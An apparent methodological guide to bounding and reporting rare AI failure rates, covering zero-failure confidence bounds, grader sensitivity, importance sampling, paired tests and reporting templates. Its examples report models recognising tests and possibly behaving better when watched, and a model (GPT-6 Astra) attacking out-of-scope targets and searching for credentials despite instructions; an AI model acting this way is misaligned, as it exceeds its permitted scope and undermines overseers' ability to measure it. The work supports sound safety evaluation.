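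The evaluator needs no correction for multiple comparisons if she gives a single verdict and passes the system only when all 20 categories show no failures. A pass claims that every category's failure rate is below 5.8%. If that claim is false, at least one category has a rate of 5.8% or higher, and that category would show no failures at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other 19 to show no failures as well can only make a false pass less likely.

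She could also pool the 1,000 prompts and report an upper bound of 0.30%. This is a valid bound on the average rate across the 20 categories, but it is a poor guide to the rate in any one of them. If one category has a rate of 6% and the others never fail, the average is 0.30%, and the system will still complete all 1,000 trials without a failure 4.5% of the time. Readers who see only the pooled figure may believe that the rate for every kind of harm is below 0.3%.

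### When the required number of trials is out of reach

For very rare failures, ordinary sampling takes too many trials to be practical. Several methods get more information from each trial, but they all require assumptions that simple counting doesn't.

Importance sampling tests situations where failures are likely more often than they occur in ordinary use, then weights the results to correct for this. If a type of file server is 50 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, each failure on it counts as one fiftieth of a failure. Kim and colleagues used this method on variations of school mathematics problems, where a failure was a wrong answer by majority vote. Failures were concentrated on few inputs. For example, 82% of one model's errors on one problem template occurred when a certain fraction in the question was 2/7. The method first samples all inputs equally, then repeatedly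 shifts towards those that produced failures. Ordinary sampling needed up to 156 times as many trials to reach the same width of confidence interval, but for most combinations of model and template the ratio was much smaller, often between two and ten.

If no input fails, the method has no failures to guide it and keeps sampling all inputs equally. For combinations with no failures in a million trials, Kim and colleagues used the exact binomial interval, whose upper end was 0.00053% at 99% confidence. They also always drew between 10% and 50% of inputs from the ordinary distribution, in case the learned one missed something. With a 10% share, the failure rate in the test is at least one tenth of the true rate. After 299 trials from such a mixture without a failure, an evaluator could guarantee only that the true rate is below 10%, unless she knew that the sampling had targeted the right inputs.

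*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 0.3% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely response, but gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9% when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses per request. To avoid so much sampling, they alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful answers more often, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of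 the time.

This approach requires access to the model's weights and a reliable automatic judge of harm. When checking their estimates, the researchers also left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had contained no failures, so the check doesn't cover the rarest failures.

They then extrapolated to requests they hadn't tested. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. Even if F(τ) is 99.9%, a thousand new requests have a 63% chance of including one above τ. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, gives an estimate of F beyond the values observed. Predictions from 30% of the requests were close to the results for the other 70%. But all the requests were rewordings of the same 309 originals, split at random, so the new requests closely resembled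 the old ones, and requests from real users may differ more.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) introduced this kind of forecast for deployed models. It suggests that later work test how well the extreme-value curve fits, check whether the evaluation set reaches the tail, and add uncertainty estimates. Without these, a forecast is not equivalent to a binomial upper bound, even if it concerns much rarer failures.

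A guided search for inputs that cause failures can provide a lower bound on the failure rate. Suppose a search finds that the model always deletes backups when a folder name contains a certain word, and 0.2% of real requests involve such a folder. The failure rate is then at least 0.2%, and may be higher because the search may have missed other causes. If the search finds no cause, the lower bound is zero, and the evaluator still needs a separate method to obtain an upper bound.

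Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared searching for inputs that trigger a rare output with fitting a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolating it. Both methods did better than ordinary sampling, and searching did best. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied small models, where the searches often found no input that triggered the rarest outputs (probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000) and so gave an estimate of zero. Extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

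Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a very rare event into more common steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million could be six steps with a probability of one in ten each, and a small sample is enough to estimate each step. This method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the extrapolation method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that this tendency may be preferable in audits for catastrophic risks. The events in these experiments were single words or word fragments produced by models with one to four layers, so it is unclear how well the methods would work for something as complex as an agent deleting a backup.

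## Grader errors, test conditions and scale of use

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation between batches of trials. An evaluator who relies on it alone assumes that she recorded every failure and that real use resembles the test. If either assumption is wrong, the true failure rate can be well above her upper bound, and more trials of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

### Failures the grader misses

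In the backup test, a program can compare the file server before and after each run. Other behaviours, such as giving dangerous advice, are harder to score, so evaluators often use a second language model to judge them. Grader sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that the scoring method detects.

If the true failure rate is p and the grader catches a fraction s of failures and raises no false alarms, it flags each trial with probability sp. The chance of no flags in n trials is then (1 − sp)^n, so the usual calculation gives an upper bound U on sp, and the upper bound on p is U/s. False alarms don't invalidate this bound, because they can only raise the flagged rate above sp.

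Suppose a grader flags none of 300 trials, which gives an exact one-sided 95% upper bound of 1.0% on the flag rate. The grader also flags 18 of 20 transcripts of known failures, so its estimated sensitivity is 90%. Dividing by 90% gives a bound of 1.1% on the failure rate, but 20 transcripts are too few to estimate the sensitivity precisely. The Wilson interval for 18 out of 20 is 70% to 97%, and dividing by the lower end gives a bound of about 1.4%.

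This 1.4% bound has only about 92.5% confidence, because the bound on the flagged rate may be too low 5% of the time and the lower end of the sensitivity interval may be too high another 2.5% of the time. Two one-sided 95% bounds would guarantee only 90%. To keep 95% overall, the evaluator can allow each bound a 2.5% chance of error. The bound on the flagged rate is then 1.22%, the exact lower limit on the sensitivity is 68.3%, and the bound on the failure rate is 1.8%.

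A grader with a perfect calibration score can still miss failures. If the grader had found all 20 known failures, the lower end of the Wilson interval for its sensitivity would be 84%, and the bound on the failure rate would be 1.2%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) handles this with a Bayesian simulation that includes the uncertainty in sensitivity even when the grader missed nothing in calibration.

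The evaluator also has to find 20 known failures, and an evaluation with no observed failures doesn't provide any. She will usually take them from another model or write them herself, and the grader may be better at detecting those than the failures of the model she is testing. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well a judge told right from wrong answers to biology questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. The same judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. If the evaluator's grader catches 90% of the known failures but only 50% of the tested model's failures, her upper bound on the failure rate should be 2.0%, not 1.1%.

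Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found an extreme case in an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated gate meant to catch faulty conversations flagged none of 100 conversations, in which a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. With 0 of 23 detected, the lower limit on the gate's sensitivity is zero, so its results can't put an upper bound on the defect rate. The gate missed the defects mostly because the developers had not connected it to the scores of a language-model judge, which wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. The gate reacted only to missing replies and a few fixed checks. The study covers a single product, but it's a good reason to measure the sensitivity of the whole process, from the transcript to the reported count.

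### Correcting rates measured by a judge

When the judge flags some trials, false alarms matter too. If f is the share of harmless trials that it flags, then

flagged rate = s × p + f × (1 − p), and so p = (flagged rate − f)/(s − f).

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for screening tests. A judge that detects 90% of failures and flags 5% of harmless trials will flag 8% of all trials when the true failure rate is 3.5%. If the judge flags nothing, the formula gives zero or a negative number, so the evaluator has to use U/s instead.

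Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate s and f from responses that people have also labelled, and build a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both. They simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. The corrected interval had close to 95% coverage at every true accuracy they tried, while the interval based on the judge's raw scores had almost no coverage except at a few accuracies. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, the corrected interval had between 95% and 99% coverage for six models.

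The correction is less useful when failures are rare. Lee and colleagues work out when it gives a more precise estimate than having people score the same number of randomly chosen trials. By their calculation, a judge that is right 95% of the time on both good and bad responses gives a more precise estimate only if the failure rate is between 6.3% and 93.7%. Even with a judge that is right 99% of the time, the failure rate must be above 1.0%.

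*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) translates a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate. If the grader flags 90% of true failures (s) and 5% of non-failures (f), a 1% limit on the true failure rate becomes a 5.85% limit on the flagged rate. A system that never fails would have a flagged rate of 5%, so the evaluator has to tell 5% from 5.85%, which takes thousands of trials and a very precise estimate of f. The paper's method tightens the threshold to allow for errors in the estimates of s and f. But if the calibration data contain no false alarms, its formula treats f as exactly zero, just as the Wald interval treats the failure rate as exactly zero when no failures are observed.

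### Discarding flagged cases

Suppose the judge flags 6 of 300 trials. The evaluator reads those six transcripts, decides all are false alarms, and reports zero failures with a bound of 1.0%.

She may be right, because judges raise many false alarms. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and rated only 1,437 harmful. But a review of flagged cases can only lower the failure count. Nobody reads the other 294 transcripts, so any failures the judge missed stay uncounted, as do real failures that the reviewer wrongly dismisses. If the judge detects 90% of failures and the reviewer dismisses one real failure in five, their combined sensitivity is 72%, and the bound rises from 1.0% to 1.4%.

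Doubtful cases are the main danger, because a reviewer who knows that one confirmed failure would block a release has a reason to call them false alarms. The evaluator should therefore write down what counts as a false alarm before she reads any transcripts. She should also record how many cases the judge flagged and how many she confirmed, dismissed or left unresolved, with a reason for each dismissal. In one batch, Zhang and colleagues logged 147 suspected defects, of which reviewers confirmed 85 and refuted 22. They neither confirmed nor refuted the other 40, and a reader who saw only the 85 would not know about them.

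Readers can use these counts to work out how much the result depends on the review. If all six flagged trials were real failures, the exact one-sided 95% bound would be 3.9% instead of 1.0%.

Human annotators miss failures too. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently label the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one annotator had missed a real defect.

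For a few hundred trials, the simplest remedy is to have people read every transcript. Reading a random sample of the transcripts the judge didn't flag takes less time but gives much weaker evidence. If the evaluator reads 60 and finds no failures, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that the judge missed failures in at most 4.9% of the unflagged trials.

### Test prompts and real use

A bound from a test applies to the population of inputs from which the evaluator drew the trials. Even a bound that covers new scenarios covers only scenarios of the same kind as those tested, and real users may bring other kinds.

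Kaur gives a counterexample that shows how much failure rates in testing and deployment can differ. A model fails on every input of a certain kind, which the test almost never samples but which makes up almost all real use. For instance, the model might delete backups whenever a server stores them under an unusual name. If one in 10,000 test servers uses such a name, 300 trials will show no failures 97% of the time. If 99% of customers' servers use one, the model will delete backups in 99% of real uses. A test with no failures therefore puts no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment unless the evaluator makes an assumption that connects test conditions to real use.

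One such assumption is that no kind of input is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test. The deployment failure rate is then at most w times the test failure rate, because each kind of input contributes at most w times as much to the failure rate. With 300 trials and no failures, and w = 5, the bound is 5%. In Kaur's counterexample, with the figures above, w is 9,900, so the bound is far above 100% and useless. An evaluator can make w close to 1, at least until usage changes, by sampling test inputs from records of real use.

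Kaur compared the prompts in two adversarial benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that real users had put to chatbots, to see how closely public tests resemble real use. The comparison converted text to numbers in two ways, one using word frequencies and the other using a neural network that places sentences with similar meanings close together. The average similarity among the benchmark prompts was 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and user questions. On other distance measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user questions, so agreement between the benchmarks is weak evidence about deployment.

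Kaur limits this finding to ordinary use, because deployment also includes deliberate attacks, misuse, and requests in other languages or in code. An adversarial benchmark might differ greatly from ordinary questions but resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could be used to check this. The direction of the error is also unclear. A benchmark bound may be too high for ordinary users, whose questions probably provoke fewer harmful answers than adversarial ones, and too low for skilled attackers.

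Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve models, when asked, could rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measures whether models can recognise a test, not whether they act on it. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and would otherwise fail equally often on all scenarios, the bound changes in the same way as with a grader that misses failures. A model that recognises 80% of the trials shows only a fifth of its failures, so 300 clean trials give a bound of 5%. The evaluator would have to estimate the percentage of trials recognised in her own test, because it can't be calculated from the *EvalDetectBench* figures.

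### From a test to a million uses

A small upper bound can still allow many failures when a system has many users. After 1,000 trials with no failures, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.3%. Even with a perfect grader and test conditions identical to real use, that result is compatible with about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

The evaluator may also want to know how likely it is that the next m uses will all be free of failures. This requires a prior. Under the uniform prior, the probability of n clean trials is the average of (1 − p)^n over all rates from 0 to 100%:

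∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

In the same way, the probability that n trials and the m uses after them are all clean is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that the next m uses are clean, given that the n trials were:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When the number of future uses m equals the number of clean trials n, the chance that all m uses are clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over one half. After 1,000 clean trials, the chance of another 1,000 clean uses is about 50%, and so is the chance of another 100 after 100 or another 100,000 after 100,000. With m = 1 the formula becomes (n + 1)/(n + 2), the law of succession mentioned in the title of Wilson's 1927 paper.

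This chance depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near zero, raises it to about 71% when m = n.

| Uses after 1,000 clean trials (m) | Chance that all are clean, uniform prior | Chance that all are clean, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 9.1% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3.2% |

A similar point holds without any prior. A system with a failure rate of 0.07% has about a 50% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, and the same chance for the next 1,000 uses. It may well pass the test and then fail within as many uses.

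Once a system is in use, the developer can treat each use as a further trial. These trials come from the right population, but sensitivity is usually much lower because most failures go unreported. If users report 5% of failures and the developer receives no reports in 100,000 uses, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003% divided by 0.05, or 0.06%. That is a fifth of the bound from 1,000 trials with no observed failures and a perfect grader. However, it is only as reliable as the 5% figure, which the developer has to estimate separately, for example by reading a random sample of conversations.

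## Comparing two failure rates when one of them is zero

Developers often find a few failures in a test, change the system, test it again and report that the change "reduced failures to zero". The claim compares two failure rates, and both are uncertain.

Suppose a new model deletes a backup in 3 of 50 runs. The developer adds a warning to the model's instructions, and the model deletes no backups in 50 further runs. The warning may still have had no effect, because the first 50 runs give only a rough estimate of the old failure rate. The Wilson interval for 3 failures in 50 is 2.1% to 16.2%. Without any improvement, 50 clean runs would happen only 4.5% of the time if the true rate was 6% (0.94^50), but 35% of the time if it was 2.1%.

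### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, compares two rates without assuming that either is known. Suppose the warning made no difference. All 100 runs are then alike, and the three failures could have fallen on any three of them. The probability that all three fell among the first 50 is

(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) = 0.121.

If the warning has no effect, the opposite result, with all three failures in the second 50 runs, is equally likely. A two-sided test counts both results, which gives a p-value of 0.24. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two rates are equal, so a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they claim a difference.

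| Failures before (of 50) | Failures after (of 50) | Fisher's p-value, two-sided | Newcombe's 95% interval for the reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.24 | −2.1 to 16.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.6 to 18.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.9 to 21.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.027 | 2.4 to 23.8 |

With 50 trials of each version, the old version must fail at least six times for zero failures in the new version to give p < 0.05 in a two-sided test. In a one-sided test, which counts only improvements, five failures are enough.

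A test of this size will usually fail to detect even a perfect fix. If the old version's true failure rate is 6% and the warning eliminates every failure, the old version fails six or more times in 50 runs only 8% of the time. In the other 92% of experiments, it fails too few times for the evaluator to show that the warning had any effect.

### Newcombe's interval for the difference

The p-value doesn't show how large the improvement might be, so the evaluator needs an interval for the difference between the two rates. In 1998, R. G. Newcombe compared eleven ways of calculating this interval and recommended one based on the Wilson interval, according to NCSS's statistics software manual *Two Proportions*.

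She starts with a separate Wilson interval for each version, which is 2.1% to 16.2% for the old one and 0 to 7.1% for the new one. The observed reduction is 6 points. The true reduction would be smaller if the old rate were really near the bottom of its interval and the new rate near the top of its own. Chance is unlikely to push both that far at once, so Newcombe's method combines the two distances as the square root of the sum of their squares:

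lower end = 6.0 − √[(6.0 − 2.1)² + (7.1 − 0)²] = 6.0 − 8.1 = −2.1.

For the upper end, she uses the distances in the other direction. The new version's lower limit is zero, the same as its observed rate, so it adds nothing:

upper end = 6.0 + √[(16.2 − 6.0)² + (0 − 0)²] = 16.2.

The reduction therefore lies between −2.1 and 16.2 points, where a negative value means the new version fails more often. The Wald interval for the difference, −0.6 to 12.6 points, is too narrow because the zero failures observed after the change add nothing to its standard error. With four failures before the change, the Wald interval would exclude zero even though Fisher's p-value would be 0.12.

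Fisher's test and Newcombe's interval can also disagree. With five failures, for example, the interval excludes zero but p is 0.056. Fisher's test keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, and usually well below it, while Newcombe's interval is designed for coverage close to 95%. An evaluator who will use the result to decide whether a system passes should choose in advance which of the two to use.

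### How large a reduction the data support

A fall from three failures to none is a 100% reduction in the observed rate, but the evidence for a reduction of any particular size is much weaker. Suppose the new version's failure rate is r times the old one's. If failures are rare and both versions have the same number of trials, each failure comes from the old version with probability 1/(1 + r), so the chance that all k failures do is 1/(1 + r)^k. Setting this to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on r:

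r = 0.05^(−1/k) − 1.

For k = 3 this bound is 1.7, so the new version might fail 70% more often than the old one. For k = 6 it is 0.65, so the evaluator can claim that the warning cut the failure rate by at least 35%. With no failures after the change, she needs eight before it to claim that the rate halved, and 32 to claim a 90% reduction.

These calculations also assume that the evaluator did not choose the first result because it was bad. Suppose she tests 20 categories of harm with 50 trials each, and the true failure rate is 2% in all of them. There is an 80% chance that at least one category shows three or more failures. If the developer then works on that category and the change has no effect, a repeat test will show no failures 36% of the time. The evaluator can avoid this problem by running the old version again alongside the new one and comparing only the fresh results.

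### Why overlapping intervals don't settle the question

Two failure rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, can mislead. With six failures before the change and none after, the Wilson intervals are 5.6% to 23.8% and 0 to 7.1%, which overlap. But Fisher's p-value is 0.027, and Newcombe's interval for the difference excludes zero.

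The two 95% intervals are separate only if the observed difference exceeds the sum of two distances, from the higher rate down to its lower limit (6.4 points) and from zero up to its upper limit (7.1 points). That sum is 13.5 points. Newcombe's method requires the difference to exceed only the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 9.6 points. The observed difference of 12 points is therefore significant by Newcombe's method, even though the intervals overlap. When two rates are measured equally precisely, requiring separate 95% intervals is equivalent to requiring a p-value below about 0.006.

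Two 95% Wilson intervals that don't overlap indicate that the failure rates differ, provided the trials are independent. If the intervals overlap, the rates may still differ, and the evaluator has to calculate the interval for the difference.

### When both versions ran the same scenarios

Fisher's test assumes that the two sets of trials are unrelated. If the evaluator ran both versions on the same 50 scenarios, once each, she can compare them scenario by scenario with McNemar's test. Scenarios where both versions failed or both passed don't help to tell them apart. Let b be the number of scenarios where only the old version failed, and c the number where only the new one did. If the versions are equally safe, each of these b + c scenarios is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is

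2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, m)] / 2^(b + c),

where m is the smaller of b and c. If b = c, the formula gives a value above 1, and p is 1.

When the new version never fails, c is zero and the formula for McNemar's p-value simplifies to 2/2^b. Three failures by the old version give p = 0.25, five give 0.063 and six give 0.031, regardless of the number of scenarios. Pairing therefore hardly helps when the new version has no failures, but it helps more when some remain. If the old version fails on 8 of 50 scenarios and the new one on 2, Fisher's p-value is 0.092. If the old version also failed on both of the scenarios where the new one fails, b is 6 and c is 0, and McNemar's p-value is 0.031.

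Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, used the exact McNemar test to compare versions of an agent that clicks and types on web pages. Each version ran the same 55 episodes (11 tasks with five random seeds each). The two strongest versions beat the original by two episodes, or 3.6 percentage points, with p-values between 0.50 and 0.69. The test gives 0.50 when only two episodes have different outcomes and both favour the new version.

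Pairing doesn't make the scenarios independent. When Gan and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 25 seeds per task, one version reached p = 0.001, but that result no longer counted as a credible improvement once they grouped the episodes by task.

### The trials needed to detect a halving

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting that a change halved the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The usual approximation for the number of trials per version is

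n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The first factor is 6.183, the sum in brackets is 0.014875 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so n is 3,679. Kaur gives the same figure, and 4,670 for a two-sided test. In Kaur's simulations, a comparison with 520 prompts per model, the size of AdvBench, has a power of 22.6%.

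Showing that a single model's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures. Detecting a difference of half a percentage point between two models takes 7,358 trials in total, about 25 times as many, because the evaluator has to measure both rates precisely. Even if a change eliminates every failure, the evaluator needs about 790 trials per version to have an 80% chance of seeing at least six failures in the old version, the minimum for zero failures in the new version to be a significant difference.

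Comparing rarer failures takes even more tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, reports a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol ran the same number of tasks and each flag came from a different task, the rates are 0.063% for Astra and 0.135% for Sol, and Newcombe's interval for the reduction is 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points. The interval excludes zero, so the reduction is clear with this many tasks. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

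### How strongly a clean result favours the lower rate

A developer may have no test of the old version and claim only that the new one fails at 0.05% and not at 0.1%. The likelihood ratio measures how well a result supports such a claim. It is the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. For n clean trials it is

[(1 − p_high)/(1 − p_low)]^n.

The chance of seeing no failures in 520 trials is 59.4% if the true failure rate is 0.1% and 77.1% if it is 0.05%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. A ratio of 1 would favor neither rate. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now put the chance of the higher one at 44% instead of 50%.

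One failure in 520 trials has a likelihood ratio of 1.54 for the same two rates, so it favours the higher rate more strongly than a clean result favours the lower one. Kaur shows that this ordering reverses as failures become more common. When the lower rate is half the higher one, the likelihood ratio is about e^(−x) for a clean result and about 2e^(−x) for a single failure, where x = n × p_high/2. The two results are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when x = (ln 2)/2, which for 520 trials gives p_high = 0.133%.

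Each entry in the table is the factor by which the result favours one rate over the other, calculated from exact probabilities for 520 trials.

| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 in favour of 0.5% | 6.8 in favour of 0.5% |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 in favour of 0.25% | 1.8 in favour of 0.25% |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.7 in favour of 0.1% | 1.2 in favour of 0.2% |
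| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 in favour of 0.05% | 1.5 in favour of 0.1% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 in favour of 0.005% | 1.9 in favour of 0.01% |

Kaur's result holds, but it's easy to misread. At 1% against 0.5%, a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure, but both favour the lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time would fail about five times in 520 trials on average. One failure starts to count in the model's favour above 0.267%, twice the crossing rate. The comparison concerns only how often the model fails. If the question is whether the model can produce a particular harmful output at all, one failure that the evaluator can reproduce is strong evidence that it can, while a clean result is almost no evidence about whether it can produce a rare output.

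### Two OpenAI models in the same test

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a comparison of how often OpenAI models completed an attack on targets outside the permitted scope in simulated cyber security challenges, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

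AISI's technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), describes 100 scenarios with five runs each, but its main text doesn't state how many runs each percentage is based on. Without those numbers, readers can't calculate a Wilson interval for either rate, or an upper bound for GPT-5.5's zero. Assuming 500 runs per model would be a guess, especially for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios.

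The gap between Astra and Sol is too wide to attribute to chance unless there were very few independent runs. Even with 30 runs per model, rates like these would mean about 9 failures for Astra and 2 for Sol, with a Fisher's exact test p-value of 0.04. It is harder to tell whether GPT-5.5's zero differs from Sol's 6.3%. If both had the same number of runs, the difference would be significant only if Sol had at least six failures, which at that rate would take about 95 runs per model.

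AISI does give exact counts for a smaller comparison. It added a sentence to Astra's instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and in 4 of 49 with it. The Wilson intervals are 38.5% to 65.2% and 3.2% to 19.2%, and Newcombe's interval for the reduction is 26 to 58 percentage points. The runs all came from the 10 scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing, so the interval for the reduction doesn't cover the sentence's effect on other scenarios. It is also too narrow for new scenarios of this kind, because the runs repeat the same 10.

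A confidence interval doesn't show why the two models differ. AISI's researchers found that Astra was more likely than the earlier models to remark that its surroundings might be simulated, and they think this may account for part of the increase. If so, the gap between the models could be smaller in real use than in the test, regardless of the number of runs.

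## How to report a failure rate, and what current reports state

GPT-5.5 never attacked an out-of-scope target in AISI's tests, but without the number of runs, readers can't tell how high the true rate could plausibly be. With 50 runs, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound would be 5.8%, and with 500 runs it would be 0.6%. The number of runs, like most of the other information a report needs, is easy to include because the evaluator already has it when the test ends.

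### What to state

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Failures and trials as whole numbers (k and n) | Readers can calculate any interval from them; a percentage hides the size of the test |
| What one trial is, and how several runs become one result | The same data give different rates per prompt, per response and per campaign |
| The number of scenarios, the runs per scenario, and a value or upper limit for ρ | Repeated runs tell readers more about the tested scenarios than about new ones |
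| Which runs the evaluator left out, and under what rule | Crashed or unfinished runs may contain the failures |
| The interval method, the confidence level, and whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided | After a clean result, common 95% bounds range from about 2.5/n to 3.8/n |
| The upper bound if k = 0, and both ends of the interval otherwise | Once there are failures, the lower end shows how often the system fails at the least |
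| The grader, its measured sensitivity with the counts behind it, and any flags that a reviewer dismissed | A grader that misses failures makes the bound too low |
| The planned number of trials, the stopping rule and any earlier attempts | A test that the evaluator repeats until it passes can certify almost any system |
| The population of scenarios or uses that the claim covers | The bound doesn't apply outside it |
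| The model version, its settings, and whether safeguards were on | A change to any of these may change the failure rate |
| Who ran the test, and their ties to the developer | Someone who gains from a pass has more reason to resolve doubtful cases in the system's favour |

Kaur proposes a longer template with 22 fields, which an evaluator would complete for every harm category and every model. Kaur says that filling it in is mostly a matter of reporting rather than new measurement. That is true of the counts and the trial unit, but other fields require new measurement. For example, the evaluator has to run reworded prompts to find out how consistently a model responds to them.

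Kaur's template also lets the evaluator either estimate ρ from the run or give an upper limit for it. If the run had no failures, only the upper limit is possible. A sensible compromise is to put the counts, the bound on the failure rate and the population next to the result, and everything else in an appendix.

Suppose an evaluator runs each scenario three times, and on one scenario the model has a 30% chance of failing each run. If she counts a scenario as failed when any run fails, she will count this one as failed 66% of the time. If she goes by the majority of the three runs, she will count it as failed only 22% of the time. Majority voting is common in tests of ability, where it reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but in a safety test it hides occasional failures, which are often the ones the evaluator is looking for.

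Evaluators also need to say which items they used while preparing the test. Many adjust their prompts over several rounds to get the behaviour they want to measure, and items from those rounds can't count as trials. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, published a guide for evaluators in July 2026. The guide, *Best Practice*, suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final evaluation as a starting point. With a set of 400 prompts, that leaves 80 to 120. If the final evaluation finds zero failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3.7% with 80 prompts and 2.5% with 120, compared with 0.75% for all 400. The guide adds that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

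A complete report on the backup test can still be short:

> The model deleted a backup in 0 of 300 runs (100 scenarios, three runs each). We drew the scenarios at random from our customers' server configurations, fixed the number of runs in advance and ran the test once. No run crashed or timed out. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1.0% for these scenarios and 3.0% for new scenarios of this kind. A program compared each server before and after the run, and it detected all 20 deletions we staged to check it. The two bounds rise to 1.5% and 4.4% when we allow for the uncertainty from so small a check.

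The last sentence applies the grader correction, with a 2.5% error allowance on each side and an exact lower limit of 83% on the grader's sensitivity. A larger check of the grader would lower the adjusted bounds without more model runs.

### Three statements, rewritten

The sentence "No harmful behaviour was observed" omits the number of runs, who looked for the behaviour, and how. For 100 scenarios run three times each, the evaluator could write instead: "0 of 300 runs; 95% upper bound 1.0% for these scenarios, 3.0% for new scenarios of this kind." The first bound is calculated from the 300 runs and the second from the 100 scenarios.

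Someone who will use the model on other servers needs the 3.0% figure, but it is valid only if the scenarios are a fair sample of some larger group. An evaluator who wrote all 100 scenarios herself, without such a group in mind, should either omit the figure or say that it was calculated as if her scenarios had been drawn at random.

A reader will probably take a reported "0%" to mean no failures, but it may be a rounded rate. In a table of whole percentages, four failures in 1,000 runs also appear as 0%. The exact one-sided upper bound is 0.3% if there were no failures and 0.9% if there were four. More decimal places would distinguish these two cases, but readers would still have to guess n. The evaluator should write "4 of 1,000 runs (0.4%); 95% Wilson interval 0.2% to 1.0%".

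The lower end of that interval also matters. If a table reports four deleted backups as 0%, readers can't see that the model is capable of deleting them. The evaluator should also describe each of the four failures, since there are so few.

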